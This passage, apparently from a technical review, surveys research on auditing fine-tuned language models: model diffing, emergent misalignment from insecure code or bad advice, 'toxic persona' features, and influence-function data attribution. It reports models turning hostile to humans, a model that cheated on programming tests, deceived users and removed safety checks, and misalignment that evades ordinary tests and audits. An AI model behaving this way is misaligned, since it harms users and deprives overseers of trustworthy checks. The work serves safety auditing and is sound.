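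The differences revealed the subject of the training even though the web texts were unrelated to it. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that subject. Steering produced text much like the fine-tuning data. An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to the two models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the model organisms. Without the results, the best agent did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

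An auditor with the fine-tuning set would already know that the subject was cake, so they could predict most of this signal. But they would also have to predict that it appears on unrelated text. Comparing the training answers with the base model's answers to baking prompts gives no reason to expect cake in activations on random web pages. After narrow training, the auditor should expect the subject to appear in activations on any text, or it will fill the list of residuals.

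Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested the idea by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average difference with the base model's. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. Adding unrelated text to the training weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale. Broad chat training left little or no trace. These models are therefore easier to read than those produced by ordinary commercial fine-tuning, where the data covers many subjects.

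A diff can also consist entirely of side effects. When Kempf and colleagues' two methods missed the planted assumption that the user is a woman, they reported other real differences: the model's answers had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive or incomplete. If the training answers were also short, an auditor with the data could have set the difference in length aside, but nothing in the diff would have pointed to the assumption. Both methods did find the planted behaviour in the model trained on risky financial advice, but it was a small part of the diff. The finding about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of unseen prompts.

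More sensitive methods find more of the planted material, but also more ordinary material. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to every possible next word on general text, and counts which words fine-tuning most often raises. The method still found the subject of the training when the researchers mixed in twice as much unrelated text. On models with injected biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases in a single pass. For a model trained on false facts about cake and computer code, the researchers sorted the raised words into five groups. One group was about cake and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, which came from headings in the training documents, so anyone with those documents could have set that group aside as expected.

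The results also depend on how the developer trained the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three traits: false beliefs about cake, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Four ways of reading a model's internal state gave very different results depending on the training method, and SAEs gave little valid signal.

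The models were often hardest to interpret when the researchers had built the trait into the preference data that the base model's developer originally used. Of the seven, this is the closest to how a real model would acquire an unwanted trait. Methods that do well on narrowly trained models may therefore find much less when the harmful examples are scattered through a large, varied dataset. This is a reason to use the training data, which would still contain those examples, but the weak SAE results are a reason to doubt a procedure that depends on SAEs at every step.

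### The closest published work

Several studies run part of the comparison. In *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), Kassem and colleagues diffed models without access to the training data. They made three models unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, then compared each model with its original on general text. The diff was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying which academic subjects had suffered. GPT-4o did much worse when it had to guess the subjects from only the topic of the training. The gap between the guess and the diff is a rough example of a residual, though a forecast from the actual training examples might have done better than GPT-4o's guess.

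The study that comes nearest to comparing a numerical prediction with an observed change is by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Its subject is reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in an answer, $T$ its average over the model's answers, and $\omega$ the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The researchers show that

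$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

which biologists know as the Price equation. The first term is the change that comes from the model writing different answers. If half the answers contain refusal wording and a training step makes those answers 0.8 times as likely and the rest 1.2 times, the term is $0.5\times0.8-0.5=-0.1$, so refusals fall from 50% to 40%. The second term is the change in how the trait scores on the *same* answer, which is zero for a trait that can be read off the text. For an SAE feature it may not be zero, because new weights can represent the same text differently.

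Soubki and colleagues trained a tiny Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in tests. The running total from the equation closely matched the change measured on separate samples. The researchers also tracked SAE features during training on word problems, and trained only the layers above the SAE so that the second term was zero.

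Their prediction can't be used for an audit, because $\omega$ comes from the trained model. For a trait in the text, the equation holds whatever the model has learned, so any remainder is estimation error, even if the model has a hidden objective. An audit needs a prediction that a hidden objective could make wrong, so the prediction has to come from the data alone.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, come closest to a practical audit that uses the data and both models. Their auditor, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, investigates a fine-tuned model with various tools and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often the agent caught the harmful models, with the score cutoff set to allow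 a given rate of false alarms.

| What the agent could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Read the fine-tuning set | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Do both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Do both and run a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use all the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the training data helped the agent far more than questioning the models. Doing both was no better than reading the data alone, but detection at the 1% level roughly doubled when the agent could also adapt a standard safety test to what it had read. The agent had to judge harm directly, so detecting a harmful change counted as a success even if the data predicted that change, whereas subtracting the predicted changes would have hidden it. But the agent made no numerical predictions, and its score gave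 no special weight to unexpected changes.

The detection rates are less certain than they look because the researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models (20 on each of five), so a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. With all the tools, allowing that one false alarm raises detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. Even at 56.2%, a company that sells fine-tuning would get mostly false alarms if one customer model in 1,000 were harmful. Among 100,000 models, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged model in 19 would be harmful.

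## Narrowly harmful data that makes a model broadly harmful

The second company's auditor could at least find the wrong doses by reading the medical answers. In *emergent misalignment*, the fine-tuning set also contains harmful examples, but the model then behaves harmfully in unrelated conversations. This is probably the hardest of the common cases to catch by comparing the model's behavior with the surface content of the data, because the harm doesn't resemble the data in vocabulary, topic or format.

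### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a user asking for help with Python code. The user seems to know little about security, and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability, such as loose file permissions, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model gave dangerous advice and expressed hostility to humans when asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

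How often this happens varies widely with the model and the data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained a larger Olmo model on bad medical advice, and it gave answers that were both misaligned and coherent only 4.5% of the time.

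Betley and colleagues also trained two controls. One was trained on the same prompts with secure code as the answers, and it stayed aligned, as *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. The other was trained on insecure code, but its prompts gave an educational reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. It didn't become broadly misaligned either, though *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

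The separation isn't complete, because the educational models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The prompt doesn't ask for anything harmful, and the base model gave no misaligned answers with it, so the educational models weren't just following an instruction.

### Why surface content can't predict the effect

All three sets consist of Python tasks with Python answers. The secure set has exactly the same prompts as the insecure set, and the educational set has much the same answers as the insecure set. A topic model or a clustering algorithm would describe all three in the same way. Any forecast based only on vocabulary, topic and format must therefore be nearly the same for all three, so it would be wrong about either the insecure model or the controls.

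A word list comparing the educational prompts with the insecure ones would pick up the small differences, with words like "class" at the top. But no one would expect from the word "class" that a model trained without it would become hostile to humans.

An SAE might do better than a word list because a model's activations on an answer depend on the prompt before it. The same line of vulnerable code could activate different features depending on whether a teacher requested it. A useful test would be to run one SAE over the insecure and educational sets to see whether any feature separates them, and whether its label would alarm an auditor.

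The format of the training data affects how strong the misalignment is, though the controls show that it doesn't determine whether any occurs. Li and colleagues rewrote training sets in a different format while keeping their content. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly says that starting one rules out donating for six months. The rewritten version asks for a Python function that decides who may donate, and the code applies the same false rule. The advice format, which is closer to the test questions, produced more misalignment than the code format. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

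### Comparing features before and after

A deeper description of the data might predict the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for one by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer made models broadly misaligned in every field, while training on the correct answers didn't. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

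They then took an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of the GPT-4o base model while it read pretraining text, and used it in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to draw out misalignment, and averaged the activation of every feature.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
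3. They steered the original model along each of the 1,000, kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and adjusted the strength for each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They chose the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, and read the passages that activated them.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat logs, on prompts that tell the model to play a character without limits. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain, while subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

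Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the malicious ones because they make those answers more probable, and the model also picks up their other habits.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could account for the controls. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the odds that the model writes as a malicious character rather than a helpful one are 1 to 999. A malicious character gives an unsuspecting user insecure code half the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 5% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds by 10, so after three examples they are about even. If a teacher has asked for insecure code, the helpful character also supplies it half the time, so the example leaves the odds unchanged. Like the earthquake in the story of Mr. Holmes, the teacher's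 request provides another explanation, so the insecure code is no longer evidence of malice.

Models don't literally update odds this way, but the account explains why the reason for a request could matter more than the code itself. A list of topics can't explain that.

### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong examples in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment showed up in their tests when 75% of the examples were insecure code, or when 25% were subtly wrong health advice. They warn that these figures aren't safe limits, since much smaller shares of deliberately poisoned data changed models' behaviour in earlier work.

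The character model gives reason to expect a threshold like this. With the same invented numbers, a secure example roughly halves the odds of a malicious character, so the odds grow only if more than about 22% of the examples are insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active well below the observed thresholds, when 5% of the data (300 examples) was wrong. The misalignment tests still scored 0% at that stage, so a developer who relied on them would have passed the model.

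The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test too, but it was more likely than a model trained on honest solutions to deceive users about tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that stood in its way. This supports using the feature as an early warning, although it may not catch misbehaviour unrelated to the kind that led the researchers to it.

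The order of the data also matters. The researchers took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. An auditor's description of a fine-tuning set usually ignores the order of the examples, so it would be the same whether the correct examples came first or last, though the resulting models could be very different.

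Not all insecure code has this effect, either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written in real software projects, with prompts that GPT-4o added. The misaligned answers appeared together with garbled ones, and secure functions from the same source had nearly the same effect. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was barely active. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon, perhaps caused by training a model on text very unlike its own. A forecast based on the words "insecure code" in a dataset's description could therefore be wrong.

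### Finding the feature without a test for harm

These results depend on having questions that reveal the misalignment, which an auditor looking for unknown problems wouldn't have. The researchers therefore repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning sets, 100 from each. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor who read the top 100 would have found all four.

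This is encouraging because it shows that the harmful change is easy to find in an observed diff of a narrowly trained model, but it isn't a prediction, since the ranking requires the fine-tuned models. The researchers also averaged the ranking over nine models with the same problem, which would tend to push features specific to one field down the list, whereas an auditor usually has only one model.

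One experiment by the same researchers does use the base model alone. They steered the original GPT-4o along the toxic persona direction $v$ and measured how well it then predicted the training answers. For a small strength $\alpha$, the change in the loss $L$ is approximately

$$L(h+\alpha v)-L(h)\approx \alpha\, v\cdot\nabla_h L$$

If this is negative, moving the activations $h$ along $v$ makes the training answers more probable, so training can lower the loss by strengthening the feature. Steering lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice.

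The change in loss predicted which datasets were incorrect with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 for single prompts and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 prompts. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score the share of cases that are incorrect. That share is about 0.65 if the test included all 26 datasets from the main experiments, 17 of which were incorrect. Both scores are clearly better than that. However, the researchers had already found the feature by comparing the original model with misaligned ones, and had chosen it because it caused misalignment.

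### Distance from the training prompts

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, and that it looks mysterious only because researchers haven't described the training data from the base model's point of view. Their description is a single point, the average $\mu$ of the base model's activations at the last token of each training prompt. The distance of a test prompt $x$ from this centre is

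$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the base model's activation at the last token of $x$. They expected that a fine-tuned model would behave worse on prompts closer to the centre.

They fine-tuned six open models on up to four harmful datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports), making 12 combinations of model and dataset. They then sampled 2,000 prompts from a public collection of chats and kept the 822 that a small model could answer in an evil way when told to be evil. GPT-5.4 scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil from 0 to 100. The Spearman rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73. It was −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from fine-tuning.

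Distance would predict the score of a single answer less well than the 0.73 correlation suggests. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer that worked best for each model, though the relationship held across many layers. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the centre, so distance may partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. This wasn't the case for insecure code.

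A more basic limit is that the centre depends on the training prompts, not the answers. The insecure and secure sets have the same prompts, so they have the same centre and distances, but only the insecure set makes a model harmful. Distance therefore predicts where a model that has learned something harmful will show it, but not whether a model will learn something harmful, which is what the controls test.

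Distance also fails when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. The researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. This alone could move the average evil score for a question by 50 to 75 points, and distance hardly predicted the changes at all. They did better with a direction $w$ fitted by ridge regression, which minimises

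$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big((x_i-\mu)\cdot w-y_i\big)^2+\alpha\|w\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the base model's average activation over its answer to prompt $i$, $\mu$ is here the centre of the same kind of activations for the training data, $y_i$ is the fine-tuned model's evil score and $\alpha$ penalises large weights. Its correlations with the changes ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. When the researchers paraphrased the questions instead, the correlations were lower, between 0.33 and 0.42. The regression needs the fine-tuned model's scores, so it can extend an audit to new wordings but can't replace one. The size of the swings is also a warning against testing a model with one phrasing of each question.

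### Is there a general misaligned direction or persona?

Li and colleagues use their results to dispute two explanations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on one misaligned direction. They computed each model's direction by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, and found that these directions were very similar across datasets, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

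Li and colleagues also found similar directions for datasets in similar formats. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the average for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so those two directions were unrelated. The researchers then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice and counted its misaligned answers.

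| Direction removed | Misaligned and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the other model's direction more than tripled the misalignment. An auditor who used a single misaligned direction to check or repair every model could therefore make some models worse. This ablation covers only one model, though, and a direction computed from a model that seldom gives misaligned answers may be imprecise.

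The researchers argue against the persona account by comparing fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning simply switched the model to an evil character, they argue, the two should give similar results. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.75. It averaged −0.08 when the researchers instead told the original models to act evil, and +0.43 when they showed the models eight examples of evil answers.

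This argument is good against a complete switch but weaker against the persona features. The models behind the averages differ widely. In the Olmo model, the evil prompt produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as the −0.65 from fine-tuning. A system prompt also applies equally to every question, whereas fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character more on prompts that resemble the training data, which would produce the distance pattern. Wang and colleagues never claimed a uniform switch. They found that different datasets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, with insecure code the most distinctive, and that no single feature matched any of these mixtures.

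The results conflict on whether all the models have anything in common. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, including those trained on insecure code. A feature from a large SAE may pick out a shared component that averaging over whole answers blurs, or GPT-4o may differ from the open models. The two studies used different models and different methods, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Running both methods on the same model would settle much of the question.

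### What the prompts and the answers each contribute

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the effect is fixed before fine-tuning begins. The researchers recorded the model's activations on each test prompt before the harmful training, projected them onto 150 random directions, and used the squared results to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts. Models fine-tuned on different datasets differed in which questions they misbehaved on or how badly, so the training data also has an effect.

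They also compared how the activations on training prompts and test prompts moved during fine-tuning. They could reconstruct the movement on each test prompt from the 128 main directions of movement on the training prompts, with an average cosine of 0.7 to 0.9. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also moved more like them. At one of the two layers tested, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in similarity, while overlap with random directions accounted for about 3%. At the other, the final layer, it accounted for only 26%. They used only Qwen models for this part.

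This suggests that the training answers determine which way the model moves and the prompts determine how far the movement reaches, which fits the controls and the distance results. The secure and insecure sets have the same reach but push the model in different directions. An auditor mainly needs to forecast the direction, so the answers and the circumstances in which the assistant gives them matter most.

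In the same study, Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the highest-rated answers and one with the lowest-rated. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too, so even data that looks good can have unexpected effects.

### Closeness to harmful features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, give an account that doesn't need characters at all. Because features overlap, strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If fine-tuning moves the activations by an amount $\eta$ along a feature's direction $u$, the reading along a harmful feature's direction $v$ changes by

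$$v\cdot(h+\eta u)-v\cdot h=\eta\,(u\cdot v)$$

If the two features' directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, the harmful feature would increase by 0.3 for every increase of 1 in the trained feature. If the cosine is zero, the harmful feature doesn't change. A feature for careless code might be close to a feature for malice, while a feature for careful code might not.

Zhang and colleagues report that this study compared the training data, including the answers, with a harmful direction in the model, and confirmed that the geometry they share pushes the model's answers towards harm. Such a comparison could separate the insecure set from the secure one because it includes the answers, whereas distance from the training prompts could not. Tracing the misalignment to particular examples is a separate problem with its own methods.

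### Predicted in which terms?

Whether emergent misalignment counts as a predicted change depends on how the auditor describes the data, as the three sets illustrate.

| Description | Insecure code | Secure code | Insecure code for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with Python code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The answers contain security holes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant harms a user who didn't ask for it | Yes | No | No |
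| *Model becomes broadly harmful* | *Yes* | *No* | *Rarely, when a prompt mentions a class* |

Only the description in the third row matches the outcome, but it already mentions harm, and such a description is easy to write after seeing the results. The vulnerable functions from real software projects arguably fit it too, since nobody had asked for vulnerabilities, yet training on them didn't make coherent models broadly harmful. The description is still much better than the other two, though it doesn't always hold.

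The successful forecasts also relied on prior information about harm. Wang and colleagues used a feature they had selected because it causes misalignment to predict which datasets were bad. Minegishi and colleagues measured closeness to a direction already known to be harmful. The best forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* started with a search for corrupting patterns. The distance used by Li and colleagues isn't defined in terms of harm, and it can't distinguish the insecure set from the secure one. Someone may find a neutral description that can, perhaps from the gradients of the training loss, but none of these studies has one.

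Subtraction therefore has the same weakness here as with the wrong doses. The audit flags the rise in the toxic persona feature if the auditor describes the data by topic and format, but doesn't flag it if the description is good enough to predict the rise.

One solution is to keep two descriptions of the training data. The first covers vocabulary, topics, formats and length, and the auditor subtracts only the changes it predicts. The second mentions harm and serves as a warning before training. A person reviews any change it predicts, even if the data explains that change well. This protects only against harms that somebody thought to name. In the 5% mixtures, for example, an auditor without a feature for malicious characters would have seen a normal-looking dataset and a model that passed its tests.

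An auditor can still use the surface content of the training data to decide where to test. The educational models were harmless until a prompt mentioned a class, and the distance results suggest that harm concentrates near the training prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, which could hide misalignment from ordinary tests. It puts the usual questions into contexts that resemble the training data. One version places a question inside the code for a small web application, another adds a note that the user is a professional Python programmer, and a third asks the model to fill in a variable called "wish". An auditor of the medical chatbot could similarly ask general questions in the style of a patient's message or inside a prescription form.

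## Tracing a change to individual training examples

An auditor can also explain a change by finding the training examples that caused it, instead of comparing the whole fine-tuning set with the whole list of changes. This helps with emergent misalignment, where hostile answers to general questions look nothing like the Python code that led to them. It also helps with the second company's data, where the auditor can predict that the model will learn the wrong doses, but somebody still has to find the answers that teach them.

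### Training again without the examples

The surest test is to remove the suspected examples, train again from the same base model with the same settings, and see whether the change still appears. In the first company's case, the auditor can leave out the 120 answers that recommend one manufacturer's painkiller. Two training runs never come out quite alike, so the auditor also needs a model trained without 120 answers picked at random. If only the model trained without the recommendations stops favouring the brand, those answers caused the preference. Zhang and colleagues note that people often overlook settings as simple as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, when they make claims about which data misaligns a model.

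Training without certain examples shows whether the change depends on them, and training on only those examples shows whether they are enough to produce it. The two results can differ. If either of two groups of answers would teach the brand preference on its own, removing just one group changes little, although both contribute.

Testing each answer in the medical set separately would take 20,000 retrainings. Data attribution ranks the answers by their estimated contribution, so the auditor only has to retrain a few times without the top-ranked answers.

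### Influence functions

The standard estimate comes from robust statistics. Suppose we give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. The trained weights $\hat\theta$ were at the minimum of the old loss, and the minimum of the new loss is slightly elsewhere. To first order, the weights move by $\epsilon$ times $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The effect on any behaviour $\phi$, such as the loss on a test answer, is then $\epsilon$ times

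$$\mathcal{I}(z)=-\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The first term, the test gradient, describes which changes to the weights would change the behaviour. The last, the training gradient, describes how the example pushes on the weights. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the rest of the data. One example can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because there the other examples hold the weights in place.

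Suppose a model has two weights, a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0.5, and a test gradient of (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 1). Both have the same dot product with the test gradient, but A's influence is −0.25 and B's is −2. The negative sign means that giving the example more weight lowers the test loss, so the model becomes more likely to give the test answer. Removing a single example rarely changes the loss much. Removing B from a set of 20,000 means setting $\epsilon=-1/20{,}000$, which raises the test loss by only 0.0001.

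The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it, and neither is true of a language model. The Hessian would also be very large, with seven billion rows and columns for a model with seven billion weights. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which replaces the Hessian layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices.

Methods that need less computation leave out the Hessian and measure influence by comparing two gradients directly. TracIn adds up their dot products over several checkpoints saved during training. LESS adjusts the gradients to match Adam, the usual training algorithm, and computes them only for a small set of added LoRA weights. It then compresses each gradient to a few thousand random combinations of its entries. LESS is meant for picking instruction examples that resemble a small target set. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy,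 Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compresses further, to 64 numbers per layer, and computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. Its method processed all 939,343 examples of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight graphics cards.

### Replacing the test answer with a feature

A test answer is an awkward way to specify a behaviour because it contains much besides that behaviour. *Concept Influence* instead uses a feature, represented by a direction $v$ in some layer's activations $a(x)$. The auditor ranks training examples by how much they increase $v\cdot a(x)$.

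The chain rule splits each gradient into two factors. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how each activation responds to each weight. The test gradient is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$ and the training gradient is $J_{\text{train}}^\top\nabla_a L$, where $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Three simplifications then give a formula that takes much less compute.

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The influence becomes $-v^\top M\,\nabla_a L$, with $M=J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top$. This matrix describes how a push on the activations for the training example carries over, through the shared weights, to the activations on the test prompt.
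2. Replace $M$ with the identity matrix too, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a L$.
3. Training moves the activations in the direction $-\nabla_a L$. Assume that this runs from the activations on the model's own answer $y'$ to those on the training answer $y$.

The result is the *projection difference*:

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Leaving out the model's own answer reduces the calculation to the dot product $v\cdot a(x,y)$ and avoids generating an answer to every training prompt.

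The second step assumes that a lesson learned on one prompt carries over fully to every other prompt, but how far it carries over is the main question in emergent misalignment. The third step is an analogy, not algebra, so we should judge the formula by whether it works.

The plain dot product can rank training examples in the wrong order. In an invented example, the feature is "advises seeing a doctor". On a question about chest pain, the clinician's answer has a dot product of 2.5 and the base model's has 2.4. On a question about a mild cold, the clinician's has 1.5 and the base model's has 0.2. The dot product ranks the clinician's chest-pain answer first, although it teaches the model almost nothing new. The projection difference is 0.1 for chest pain and 1.3 for the cold, which ranks them correctly.

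Averaging the projection difference over the whole fine-tuning set gives the predicted change in that feature's average strength, rather than in the share of answers in which it fires. The kind of attribution that needs the least compute is therefore the earlier prediction broken down by example, so checking that prediction independently takes another method, such as gradients or retraining.

### Speed and accuracy

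The researchers timed four methods on 1,000 examples. The times for the two gradient methods leave out the cost of preparing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s | Gradients, inverse Hessian, test answers |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | The same, plus a feature direction |
| Projection difference | 142 s | Activations and the model's own answers |
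| Plain dot product | 57 s | Activations |

To test the rankings, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were harmful or wrong: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the models, and had a language model score the answers for evil and for flattery. Removing the top examples substantially lowered the score in every case. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the whole mixture and about ten times higher after training on the selected part.

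For evil in the Qwen model, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. For flattery, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data was close to the test questions, but much worse on the maths mistakes, where the dot product sometimes failed entirely. Assuming that everything learned in training carries over fully would probably cause trouble there.

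The methods also disagree about which examples matter. Scores from the two gradient methods had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets, and lower on medical advice. One ranking is not enough evidence for an auditor to name particular training examples as the cause.

The results on real data were encouraging but small. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% ranked safest by dot product gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

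### Examples that share words with the query

Influence methods tend to favour training examples that share words with the test answer. Earlier studies that *Concept Influence* cites found that the most influential examples often overlapped heavily with the test input. They also found that BM25, a decades-old formula from search engines, could match influence methods at finding the source of a fact. In the version that *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) uses, the score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

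$$\sum_{w\in q}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\frac{f_w}{k\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar D\right)+f_w}$$

where $f_w$ counts the uses of word $w$ in the document, $n_w$ is the number of documents that contain it out of $N$, $|d|$ is the document's length, $\bar D$ is the average length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. Rare words count for more, and repeated uses add less and less. In 20,000 medical answers, a drug name that appears in 200 of them would have a weight of about 4.6, and a word that appears in 19,900 would have about 0.005.

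*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions in a controlled setting where the researchers knew which training data had the target property. The methods generally favoured the right data, but to varying degrees. The recovery rate reached 86% for sentences such as "there are two cats" but only 30% for the use of words like "herself", where BM25 scored 100%. BM25 tied with the best influence method on one other kind of sentence and did worse on the rest.

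This bias matters a lot here because the auditor wants to look past surface content. If the auditor traces an answer that recommends the favoured painkiller for a headache, the top-ranked examples could all be answers about headaches, which a word search would have found. If the model gives a hostile answer about ruling the world, a method with this bias would point to examples about politics, even though insecure code caused the answer.

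Using a feature in place of a test answer helps with this. *Concept Influence* traced a violent answer about revenge that happened to mention identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the paper's method pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This is only one example, and a feature direction can also capture a subject along with a trait.

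Another remedy is to contrast good and bad answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) samples ten answers to each test question and weights each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score is above or below the question's average. This largely cancels what the good and bad answers have in common, such as being advice in English, much as a preference pair does.

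An auditor can also use word overlap as a baseline in the retraining test. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, takes the 60,000 most influential sentences that don't contain the grammatical pattern. It compares them with 60,000 picked by BM25, a word-search method, and with random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. If removing the influential sentences had no more effect than removing BM25's, the influence scores would have added nothing to a word search.

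### A fault in OLMo 2

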